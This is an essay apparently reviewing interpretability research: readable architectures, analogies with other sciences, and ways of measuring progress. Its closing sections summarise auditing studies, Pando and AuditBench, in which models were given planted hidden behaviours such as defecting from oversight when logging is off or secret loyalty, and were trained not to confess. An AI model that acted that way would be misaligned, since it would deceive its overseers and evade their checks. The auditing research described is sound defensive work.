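In a layer of four neurons, a softmax linear unit turns the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a single strong signal keeps almost all its strength. It turns (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), so a signal spread over two neurons loses most of its strength. This should encourage the network to give each feature its own neuron. Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* reports that in blinded tests, the share of neurons people could readily interpret rose significantly, with little or no loss in performance.

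The researchers also found evidence that SoLU made some features more readable by hiding others. Transformers rescale activations to a standard size between layers, which can amplify weak signals, so later layers may still use the features that SoLU suppressed. A person who looked only at the strong activations would miss these features. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a set of notes on the paper, says this could "create a false sense that one understands all the features". The network's continued use of the hidden features may also explain why SoLU reduced performance so little.

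**Top-k neurons.** A stricter rule sets weak activations to exactly zero, which leaves nothing to amplify. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each MLP, and kept only the eight strongest at each token. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each sampled neuron and used it to tell which passages activated the neuron. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with equal loss. Guessing would score 50%. A dense model with as many neurons scored 67%, so the extra neurons alone don't explain the gain.

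The dense model with equal loss needed only 1,024 neurons per layer, while the readable model needed 8,192, eight times as many. This penalty is far smaller than the one for sparse weights, but the evidence comes from very small models. The readable model also has to compute all 8,192 activations to find the eight strongest. Across 35 models, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 raised the loss by about as much as widening the MLPs 2.3 times lowered it.

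**Sparse attention.** According to Barez and colleagues, Draye and colleagues adapted an already trained language model so that each attention head attends to only a few tokens. The model's performance stayed close to the original, and its attribution graphs became simpler. This is one of the few designs that don't require training from scratch, but it leaves the MLPs as hard to interpret as before.

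**Bilinear layers.** In these, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs and applies no other nonlinear function. Each output of the layer is then a sum over pairs of inputs:

output = Σ Bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Here Bᵢⱼ comes directly from the weights. Suppose x₁ is 1 when a review contains "not", x₂ is 1 when it contains "good", and together they contribute −3x₁x₂ to a score for praise. The score then falls by 3 when both words are present, and we can see this without running the network. In an ordinary layer, the effect of a weight depends on which neurons are active.

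Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite Pearce and colleagues, who have used bilinear layers to trace circuits from the weights. The design doesn't seem to hurt performance, since Noam Shazeer found in 2020 that transformers with bilinear layers predicted text at least as well as ones with ordinary ReLU layers. But the layers are hard to analyze because, with 2,048 inputs, each output depends on about 2.1 million pairs of inputs, so researchers have to look for a few patterns that account for most of them. Two layers in a row also multiply inputs in groups of four, and three layers in groups of eight.

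A concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts that people have named, then bases its answer on those estimates. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design for images in 2020. One of their networks estimated features such as bone spurs from a knee X-ray, then used only these estimates to grade arthritis. A doctor could correct a wrong estimate and see how the grade changed.

This is harder to do in a language model. Concepts such as "geography" and "France" may be enough to predict that the next word is a French city, but not whether it is Paris or Lyon. A designer can add more concepts, each of which needs labelled examples, or let some information bypass the named concepts through an unnamed channel. The named concepts then explain less of the model's predictions as those predictions rely more on the unnamed channel.

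The estimates can also carry information unrelated to the concepts they are named for. If the next layer can distinguish 0.90 from 0.91, each estimate can have 100 distinguishable values, and ten estimates together can have 10²⁰ combinations. A network could use the second decimal place of "formal tone" to record something unrelated to tone. Rounding each estimate to yes or no removes most of this extra information, but ten concepts then allow only 1,024 combinations, far fewer than the number of words a language model chooses from.

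| Design | What it changes | Cost | What may stay unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights | Most weights are zero | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Most nonzero weights |
| SoLU | Strong neurons suppress weak ones | Little or none | Features that the suppression hides |
| Top-k neurons | Only a few neurons are active | Eight times as many neurons | Attention |
| Sparse attention | Heads attend to few tokens | Some further training | MLPs |
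| Bilinear layers | Multiplication replaces the nonlinear function | Apparently little | Combinations across layers |
| Named concepts | Predictions depend on labelled concepts | Labels, and any information that the list leaves out | Unnamed channels and extra information in the estimates |

### What special networks can show about ordinary ones

Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to deploy their sparse models. They hope to use these models to study dense ones, which works only if the two kinds of network do things in similar ways.

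To test this, they trained a four-layer sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. Training rewarded the pair for matching the dense model's predictions even when a computation began in one model and finished in the other. The researchers then switched the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type from double to single and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

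These experiments show that the dense model has a direction for the type of quotation mark and uses it. They don't show that it computes this direction with the same circuit, because the bridges are trained to match activations and predictions, and different circuits could produce the same ones. The bracket mistake is better evidence of a shared mechanism, but it is a single case.

Such networks are also useful for testing interpretability tools, even if ordinary networks work differently, because researchers know their true parts and can check whether a tool finds them. In the model with eight active neurons, each MLP output is by construction a sum of eight known directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on these outputs, with as many items as the layer has neurons and eight active at a time, so its items could have matched the true directions exactly. The SAE reconstructed the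 outputs quite accurately, but the average cosine similarity between a true direction and the closest SAE item was only 0.47. For a transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, the average was 0.71.

The transfer objection is weaker here because the SAE failed even though its assumptions were exactly right, which makes it hard to trust when they may be wrong. Had it succeeded on this network, it might still have failed on a dense one.

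Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. A typical dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, many of them unrelated, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. The experiment shows what compression can do to a known set of features, but not that ordinary training begins with such a set, because the researchers supplied this one.

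Other researchers have begun to study larger models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains models of about 416 million parameters to predict steps in mathematical proofs, with 0% to 90% of their weights set to zero. The paper can then measure how sparsity affects what researchers conclude about circuits.

Gao and colleagues propose extending this work to a series of readable models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, to learn which kinds of circuit recur. They also propose bridging a sparse model to a frontier model only on a narrow set of inputs, such as cases of deception or refusal. That would take much less computation, but someone would first have to collect the right inputs, and a kind of deception missing from them could also be missing from the sparse model.

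## Did theory come before practice in other sciences?

Developers built capable neural networks before anyone could explain them, and people on both sides of the dispute point out that engineers in other fields have done the same. In 2017 Ali Rahimi, accepting an award at a leading machine learning conference, said that machine learning had become "alchemy", a collection of tricks that work although nobody quite knows why (Windows on Theory, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, 2018). The next day Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called the comparison "insulting" and "wrong" (Synced, 2017). In his written reply, he argued that inventions have nearly always come before the theory that explains them, and gave the telescope, the steam engine, the airplane and radio as examples.

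Simon and colleagues use steam and flight to argue that a theory of deep learning is coming and will be worth having. Rahimi took a middle position in *Response to Yann LeCun*. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would help people share what they know, and thought "math for math's sake" wouldn't help.

### Steam and flight

Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. In between, James Watt and others made the engine far more efficient. Quanta Magazine (2021) describes the laws of thermodynamics as the product of this long and confusing period of experiment.

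Carnot worked out that even a perfect engine can turn only part of its heat into work, and that the limit depends on temperature and not on the fluid inside. In modern notation, with temperatures in kelvin, it is

maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. With steam at 300°C, it is about 49%. An engineer who knows this can aim for higher temperatures instead of looking for a fluid that beats the limit. Rudolf Diesel started from this reasoning when he designed his engine in the 1890s. Thermodynamics also rules out all perpetual motion machines, including designs nobody has tried. A guarantee about an AI model would similarly need to cover untested cases.

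A critic of LeCun's comparison objects in VentureBeat that such engineers built on natural science. This is partly true of steam. Newcomen relied on 17th-century experiments with air pressure and vacuums, and he could have explained what every valve in his engine was for, but he lacked a general law of heat. Developers of neural networks can't explain a network's parts this way. Steam is therefore a good precedent for a theory of training but a poor one for interpretability, because steam engineers never had to reverse-engineer their own machines.

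Early aviators had a formula for lift,

L = kSV²C

where S is the wing's area, V its speed, C a number that depends on its shape and angle, and k a constant. When the Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated, they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wings. They also concluded that k was about 0.0033 and not the accepted 0.005, which overstated lift by about half. They flew in 1903 with good measurements and no theory of why a wing produces lift.

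Such a theory soon followed. Designers could use Ludwig Prandtl's 1918 work to calculate that doubling a wing's span relative to its width roughly halves the drag that comes from producing a given amount of lift. Simon and colleagues point out that aerodynamics also explained how birds fly, and Prandtl's result helps explain the albatross's long, narrow wings. The Wrights' tests resemble pragmatic interpretability, except that the brothers knew which quantities to measure because they had a formula.

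### Where experience wasn't enough

The Atlantic telegraph cable of 1858 is a better example for people who think theory can't wait. Engineers had already laid working cables under narrower seas. In the mid-1850s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out that voltage V spreads along a long cable in the way that heat spreads along a metal bar:

RC ∂V/∂t = ∂²V/∂x²

Here R and C are the cable's resistance and capacitance per kilometre. The delay therefore grows with the square of the length. The Atlantic cable was roughly 100 times as long as the one across the English Channel, so with the same design its delay would be about 10,000 times as long.

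The company's electrician, Wildman Whitehouse, rejected this law based on his own experiments. When the signals were faint, he applied about 2,000 volts, and the cable stopped working after about three weeks. It already had faults, so the voltage was probably not the only cause. The 1866 cable, which had a thicker conductor and more insulation, worked well.

So the theory existed in 1858, but the person in charge didn't use it. The case still shows what can go wrong when engineers extrapolate from small systems to large ones, because nobody could have guessed the size of the problem from experience with short cables alone.

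Cryptography may be a closer comparison for AI safety, because opponents look for a cipher's weaknesses. Windows on Theory compares the field before Claude Shannon, and before Diffie and Hellman, to alchemy. The Vigenère cipher had a reputation as unbreakable for about three centuries, until Charles Babbage and Friedrich Kasiski worked out how to break it. Its users had plenty of experience but could not tell a secure cipher from one that nobody had broken yet. In the 1940s Shannon proved that a message is perfectly secure if its key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused.

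### Is interpretability more like biology?

Many interpretability researchers compare their work to biology rather than engineering. Josh Batson of Anthropic told *MIT Technology Review* that tracing a model's computations is "very much a biological type of analysis" and "not like math or physics", as Futurism reports. Simon and colleagues also compare interpretability to biology. They call learning mechanics the physics of deep learning, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals its psychology. They expect researchers to need all three.

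Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example of the biological approach. Olah's team studied a circuit of about 50,000 weights in InceptionV1 that detects curves:

1. They generated images that strongly activated each neuron, and grouped the neurons into families.
2. They followed the connections back from the curve detectors to the input.
3. They tested the detectors on artificial curves and found that fill and colour made no difference.
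4. They set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following their explanation, and got very similar responses.

The last step is a demanding test, and the team passed it without a mathematical theory of features.

Biologists have also achieved a lot without a unifying mathematical theory. Edward Jenner vaccinated people against smallpox in 1796, decades before the germ theory of disease. In the 1960s, researchers worked out by experiment which three-letter sequences in genes code for which amino acids. They could not have derived these matches from an equation.

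But biologists did have unifying ideas, including evolution, the cell and the gene. They also borrowed theory from other fields. The Biologist's *The new era of predictive biology* traces molecular biology to physics and biochemistry, and working out the structure of DNA from X-ray images required the physics of diffraction. Biology is therefore decent evidence that a field can advance through discoveries about how its subject is organised, but weaker evidence that more data and labour are enough.

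Biologists are also still poor at predicting what an intervention will do. According to OpenAI, only 7.9% of drugs that enter phase 1 trials are approved. The review *A dynamical perspective* describes a related problem in single-cell biology, where researchers have learned a great deal but often lack a satisfying account of the mechanism.

### Neuroscience on a microchip

That review compares the situation to an experiment by Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*. They wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would reveal how a system works if researchers had all the data they could ask for. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, because engineers understand it completely. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it started up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

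In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling the transistor stopped all three games in 1,560 cases, two in 200, and only one in 186. These 186 transistors carry out simple functions such as addition, which one game happened to need during start-up and the others didn't. From the results alone, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the chip contains "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

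Their other methods also produced results that looked like findings about brains:

| Method | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few respond strongly to certain levels | The examples have no direct role in setting the brightness |
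| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether activity in one region predicts activity in another | Some real connections | It missed an obvious one in *Pitfall* |
| Summarise all the activity with six components | Some components match the clock and the read-write signal | Knowing this explains little about how the chip processes information |

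Interpretability researchers use methods similar to several of these. They ablate parts, look for the inputs that make a neuron fire, and train SAEs, which resemble the six-component summary. The six components are the most worrying case, because some of them matched real signals and still didn't reveal how the chip is organised. A good label for an SAE feature may likewise be correct without revealing how the network is organised.

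Jonas and Kording write that the most obvious help would have been better theories, because anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. The theory in this example is an idea about which parts to expect, and it needs no new mathematics. Jonas and Kording also suggest designing experiments that isolate one computation, developing methods that search for hierarchy, and testing every method on a system people already understand. Interpretability researchers have begun to run such tests. In one, an SAE trained on a network with known parts failed to find them.

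The usual reply is that networks are much easier to study than brains. Kästner and Crook argue that researchers know a network's design, training data and weights, can run any experiment with complete precision, and can build networks specially for study. But Jonas and Kording also knew every connection in their chip and could change any transistor, so access alone can't be enough to understand a system.

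A better reply is that interpretability researchers can choose far more informative experiments. Jonas and Kording had only three start-up sequences to compare, and they acknowledge that they would learn more from disabling transistors if they could also control which instructions the chip was running. With a language model, researchers can choose both the prompts and what to patch between them. Replacing "Texas" with "California" is closer to putting a new number into an adder and checking the sum than to breaking a transistor. But researchers still have to guess that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. Such a guess is easy to make for a question about capitals, but much harder when the network has found a method no person would use.

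### Does the field lack a paradigm?

People often call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", a term from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In Kuhn's account, as Jang explains in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared framework of concepts, methods and standards. Results that don't fit it accumulate until the field enters a crisis, and a new paradigm eventually replaces the old one. A pre-paradigmatic field has no such framework yet, so researchers collect facts without agreeing on which matter.

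*Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms* (Tan, 2024) describes a thought experiment by Lucius Bushnaq about interpreting a network without the right concepts. Suppose a network has a feature that tracks entropy, and the researcher has never heard of thermodynamics. The feature becomes more active when a gas warms up, and also when two different gases mix. The researcher concludes that the feature is polysemantic. More examples wouldn't correct the mistake, because the researcher lacks the concept that connects them.

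Tan scored the field's main candidates for a paradigm out of 5:

| Candidate | Supporting evidence | Generality | Value for further work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical description of transformer circuits | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Linear representation hypothesis | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Superposition | 3 | 4 | 5 |

He thinks the description of transformer circuits is excellent but too low-level, like a full description of an animal's chemistry when the question is whether the animal has goals. His main complaint about the linear representation hypothesis is that people mostly use it to explain results they already have. The scores are one person's judgement, and he might now score superposition lower. But even if superposition was the wrong explanation for most neurons, it organised several years of research, so a paradigm can be productive without being right.

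Sharkey (2025) argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that mechanistic interpretability already has a paradigm. He thinks the field has gone through two "waves", or smaller paradigms, and that the second is in crisis. Adam Shai, who worked on belief states in transformers, agreed with much of this in a comment. He thought it unfortunate that the field had inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience, given how hard it has been to do that kind of science on brains.

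By Kuhn's criteria, interpretability is only partly "pre-paradigmatic". Researchers share methods, such as patching, and exemplary results, such as the circuit for repeated text, but they don't agree on what a "feature" is or when something has been explained. Some people use "pre-paradigmatic" just to mean that the field has no good paradigm, which is a weaker and more plausible claim.

Clearing up some of the confusion might not require a new theory. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that "feature" sometimes means a part of the model, such as a direction, and sometimes what that part represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content. Researchers can agree about one and disagree about the other.

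Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one correct set of parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the only real level. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. If they are right, the field could mature without choosing among neurons, directions and weight components.

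Even if the field is pre-paradigmatic, that doesn't mean researchers should stop experimenting and write down foundations. In one of Kuhn's examples, there were almost as many theories of electricity as leading experimenters until Benjamin Franklin's theory explained the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. The field then united around this result, which others could build on.

### Doubting one theory and doubting all of them

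In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers people who think AI is an engineering discipline that can do without deep explanations. He accepts that doubting a particular theory may be reasonable while it is new and untested, but he considers doubting theory in general a bad long-term bet. In his view, it is as if people who study epidemics dismissed genetics, or people who design bridges saw no use in modelling the wind.

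This is a good answer to anyone who would give up on theory because superposition disappointed them. But repeated disappointments should lower expectations for the next theory, at least a little. Potts also goes too far when he writes that deep causal theories "always" lead to transformative techniques and products. William Thomson, who was right about the cable, later proposed that atoms were knotted vortices in an invisible fluid. His idea helped start the mathematics of knots but was no use to chemists.

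Potts lists fields that people once dismissed as irrelevant, including number theory before modern encryption and information theory before digital communication. LeCun also lists information theory, but as a case where radio and data communication came first. Both can be right, since engineers sent telegrams long before Shannon's theory and designed modern error-correcting codes after it. Radio came before Shannon's theory but after Maxwell's equations, so whether theory came first depends on which theory one means.

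The historical cases show that engineers can succeed without theory and that theory can still add something after they have succeeded. They can't show how often either happens, because both sides choose famous examples and nobody has counted the theories that led nowhere. They also can't show whether trained networks follow simple laws, which researchers can find out only by studying networks.

The examples from other sciences also don't give a useful timetable. Companies release new models every few months, so a theory that took as long as thermodynamics would come too late for most decisions about them. Potts's plan takes this into account. He notes that when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in 2025, OpenAI found and fixed the problem without any publicly known help from mechanistic analysis. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on extensive adversarial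 testing for now, but also invest in interpretability for the long term because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

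## How can progress in interpretability be measured?

Researchers have to measure progress in interpretability itself, because the history of other sciences can't show whether the field is advancing. They usually have no correct explanation of a language model to compare theirs with, so they can only score their explanation indirectly, whereas an engineer who improves a steam engine can weigh the coal it burns.

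### Loss recovered

One common score measures how much of a model's performance survives when an explanation replaces the part it explains. Researchers measure the model's loss on ordinary text with the part intact, with the part removed, and with the explanation in its place:

loss recovered = (loss without the part − loss with the explanation) / (loss without the part − normal loss)

If the normal loss is 3.0, removing the part raises it to 10.0, and the explanation brings it back to 3.7, the explanation recovers 6.3 of the 7.0 points, or 90%.

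That is less complete than it sounds, because a rise from 3.0 to 3.7 means that the model typically gives the correct next token only about half the probability it did before (e^−0.7 ≈ 0.5). A much weaker model might also have a loss of 3.7. If loss is inversely proportional to the 0.05 power of training computation, that model would have needed only about 1/66 as much computation as one with a loss of 3.0.

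The score also depends on how researchers remove the part. If they set its activations to their average instead of zero, the loss might rise only to 5.0, and the same explanation would recover 65%.

In the published debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a sceptic pointed out that GPT-2 small closes most of the gap in loss between a badly damaged model and GPT-4. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore score well and still leave out everything that makes it more capable than GPT-2. The sceptic roughly estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance leaves a model about as good as GPT-3.5, so researchers would need around 99%.

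Existing explanations fall far short of that, even for single parts of a model. One participant estimated that replacing the attention heads that continue repeated text with code for a simple repetition rule would recover perhaps 10–20% of the loss. The best example anyone offered was a head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from copying certain earlier words. Restricting the head to roughly that job preserved 77% of its effect, but a more specific explanation preserved only 30–40%.

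A more optimistic participant replied that GPT-4 probably isn't 1% better everywhere, but may be much better in a few crucial places, which an explanation might cover. Removing parts of the model can also disturb the rest of it, so the removal itself may cause some of the lost performance. Both replies are reasonable, but an average over ordinary text can't test them because it doesn't show which predictions got worse.

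Researchers can make the score harder to inflate by converting it into the amount of training compute needed to reach it, as Bushnaq and colleagues did for their decomposed model. A more demanding test, proposed in the debate, uses a task on which a large model is far better than a small one. Researchers would add an explanation derived from the large model to the small one and check whether this closes 80% of the gap. The explanation would get no credit for grammar that the small model had already learned.

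### Would a meaningless explanation score as well?

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether SAEs also score well on networks that have learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- a copy with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
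- a copy with random weights but the original token vectors
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with a new random vector in place of each token, even when the same token occurred twice

A language model then described 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge which highlighted tokens had activated each feature. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the version fed noise scored close to chance. The scores separated trained from randomised networks better in the smaller models.

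A random network can get good standard scores because it still responds to the same word in a consistent way. An SAE can learn a feature for "trainers" or "papers", and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained models, but not in the random ones. The trained models therefore did contain more abstract features, but the standard scores didn't reflect this difference.

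*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomised the SAE instead of the model. In some versions, either the SAE's directions or the weights that determine when each feature activates stayed at their random starting values. In another, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. These are the paper's headline results:

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
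|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Descriptions predict when features activate | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| A few features identify a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact leaves related facts alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The "partly random" directions could still learn a good deal, since a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length outside its original direction. When the directions couldn't move at all, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, so training does improve SAEs. But researchers often choose between SAE designs based on small differences in these tests, and a similar difference separates a normally trained SAE from one that had to stay near its random starting directions.

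### What the benchmarks found

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares methods on four tasks and five models. One part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find the circuit, or set of components, that matters for a task. The score covers circuits of many sizes, so researchers can't raise it by choosing only the size that suits their method best (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). The other part tests whether a method can find where a model stores a variable, by changing the variable there and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

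The best method for finding variables was distributed alignment search, the trained rotation that Geiger and colleagues use to test for causal abstraction. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. Comparing SAEs with the trained rotation is a little unfair, because SAEs are trained without information about which variable matters. But neurons have the same disadvantage, and using them requires no extra training.

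Contestants in the later shared task used nonlinear methods to substantially improve the results for variables. This might be progress, but given Sutter and colleagues' result, nonlinear entries also need testing on new kinds of input and on untrained models.

In *AxBench* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared ways of steering a model and found that SAEs did worse than simple baselines, including prompting for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). They used a supervised procedure to choose and label features, which brought SAEs close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters. Poor choices of feature therefore probably caused some of the original failure, but the need for supervision weakens the case for SAEs as tools of discovery.

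SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, has problems of its own. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran its tests repeatedly on the same SAE, followed them through training, and tried versions of them on artificial data with known features. Two tests did especially badly:

- **Targeted probe perturbation** removes a few features and checks whether this damages a classifier for one profession more than classifiers for others. At one setting the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 before a single run of each could reliably tell them apart.
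- **Spurious correlation removal** checks whether deleting features can correct a deliberately biased classifier. It ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones.

At some settings, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin also compared four similar SAE designs, training each three times. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the designs that could confidently be told apart from chance variation, and four of those seven only measured reconstruction. On several tests, a different design scored best in each round of training, so some published improvements may be due to chance. The most reliable test of anything beyond reconstruction used 113 datasets, while an older version used five, so at least part of the problem seems fixable by ordinary work.

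### Predicting a hidden rule

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, measured understanding by how well it predicts new decisions. Their test works like this:

1. Invent a rule that uses one to four of ten facts about a case. For example, a model might defect from oversight if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.
2. Fine-tune a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, to follow the rule.
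3. Show GPT-5.1 ten of the model's decisions, along with the output of one interpretability tool, and ask it to state the rule.
4. Have GPT-4.1 apply the stated rule to 90 other cases, and count how often it matches the model.

They made 720 such models. Some would explain their rule correctly if asked, some had no training in explaining it, and others would confidently cite facts unrelated to it. These differences matter because an interpretability tool can look useful when the researcher could have learned the same thing by asking the model.

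When the models' explanations of their decisions were truthful, asking for those explanations worked at least as well as any tool. When the explanations were not truthful, methods based on gradients (how much the answer changes when an input changes slightly) raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt, whereas gradients gave some indication of which facts affected the decision.

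Short rules about a table of ten facts are much simpler than a frontier model's reasoning. GPT-5.1 might also have misread the more complicated tools, although a separate test measured whether each tool's scores picked out the right facts. An automated search through 78 further experiments found only small improvements over gradients, which is mild evidence that labour alone won't solve the problem.

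### Auditing models with planted secrets

In a blind game Anthropic ran in 2025, four teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it failed. The result suggests that access to the weights and training data helps, but the training data contained suspicious documents, so it is hard to tell how much the interpretability tools contributed.

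Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the game repeatable in *AuditBench* by replacing the teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess gave 56 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, with one extra tool at a time, and then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

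With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target's internals. It used a second language model to write many different passages for the target to continue. SAEs provided little benefit, and steering the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%. Activation oracles and one other kind of steering each helped on eight of the 14 behaviours.

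The researchers also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a guess. The benchmark therefore measures the tool and the agent together. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent might get much more out of an SAE.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it, and the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on these models. It helped much less with models that had learned from demonstrations. A goal that arose during ordinary training would not come from such documents, and might be harder to separate from everything else the model had learned.

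Auditors in these games also know that there is something to find. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), they get some information about the secret beforehand so that they can guess sensibly. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the success rate doesn't measure false alarms. An auditor who reported a secret loyalty in every model would score well on the models that had one, but would be useless to a developer.

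However, researchers trained these models to resist confessing, and a natural model might not resist. Zhong and colleagues argue that failures in a simplified setting are still informative, because methods that struggle there are unlikely to solve the real problem. This seems right, so a tool's failure in such a game should count for more than its success.

### What would count against each programme?

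Most of these scores compare one method with another. To compare whole research programmes, researchers need results that any programme could achieve or fail to achieve.

Testing predictions on new inputs is the measure closest to Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding. Researchers would fix an explanation, then use it to predict the model's behaviour on inputs from a different source. For comparison, someone who had spent the same time studying only the model's outputs would also make predictions. Using inputs that a weaker model gets wrong would avoid the main weakness of the loss recovered metric.

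Predicting the effects of edits is a better test of the mechanism. Before changing a part of the model, researchers would write down what the model will do after the change. Many small edits have no visible effect, so someone who always predicted "no change" could score quite well. The score should therefore count mainly the edits that have a visible effect.

Comparing explanations from independent teams would show whether an explanation depends on who produced it. Even two training runs of the same SAE from different random starts share only about 30% of their features, according to work by Paulo and Belrose that Chanin cites. Agreement wouldn't prove an explanation right, because two teams can share a wrong assumption. Disagreement doesn't matter if both explanations predict the same behaviour, as with the small XOR network, so the informative cases are those where the teams' predictions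 differ.

To measure whether a method transfers to new models, researchers would freeze it before a new model comes out, apply it to that model without adjustment, and report how often it fails and whether they could tell when it had failed.

| Programme | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| A mathematical theory | Its advance predictions about what forms in a network are no better than extrapolating from smaller networks |
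| Networks built to be readable | Circuits found in them fail to predict edits and mistakes in ordinary networks, and the extra cost stays too high to deploy them |
| A discovery about how networks are organised | Teams using the proposed parts keep dividing the same network differently, and their predictions about edits conflict |
| Better tools and more labour | Benchmark scores rise for years while prediction on new inputs hardly improves |
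| Pragmatic interpretability | Methods that win on current models keep failing on the next ones, and developers notice only afterwards |

If prompting beat probes or SAEs on a task, that would count against studying internals for that task. This result isn't in the last row because a pragmatic researcher would switch to prompting.

Supporters of any research programme can respond to a bad result by asking for more time, and some of them will be right. Results would be stronger evidence if supporters set a target score, and a date for reaching it, in advance. The Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle includes a target score but no date.
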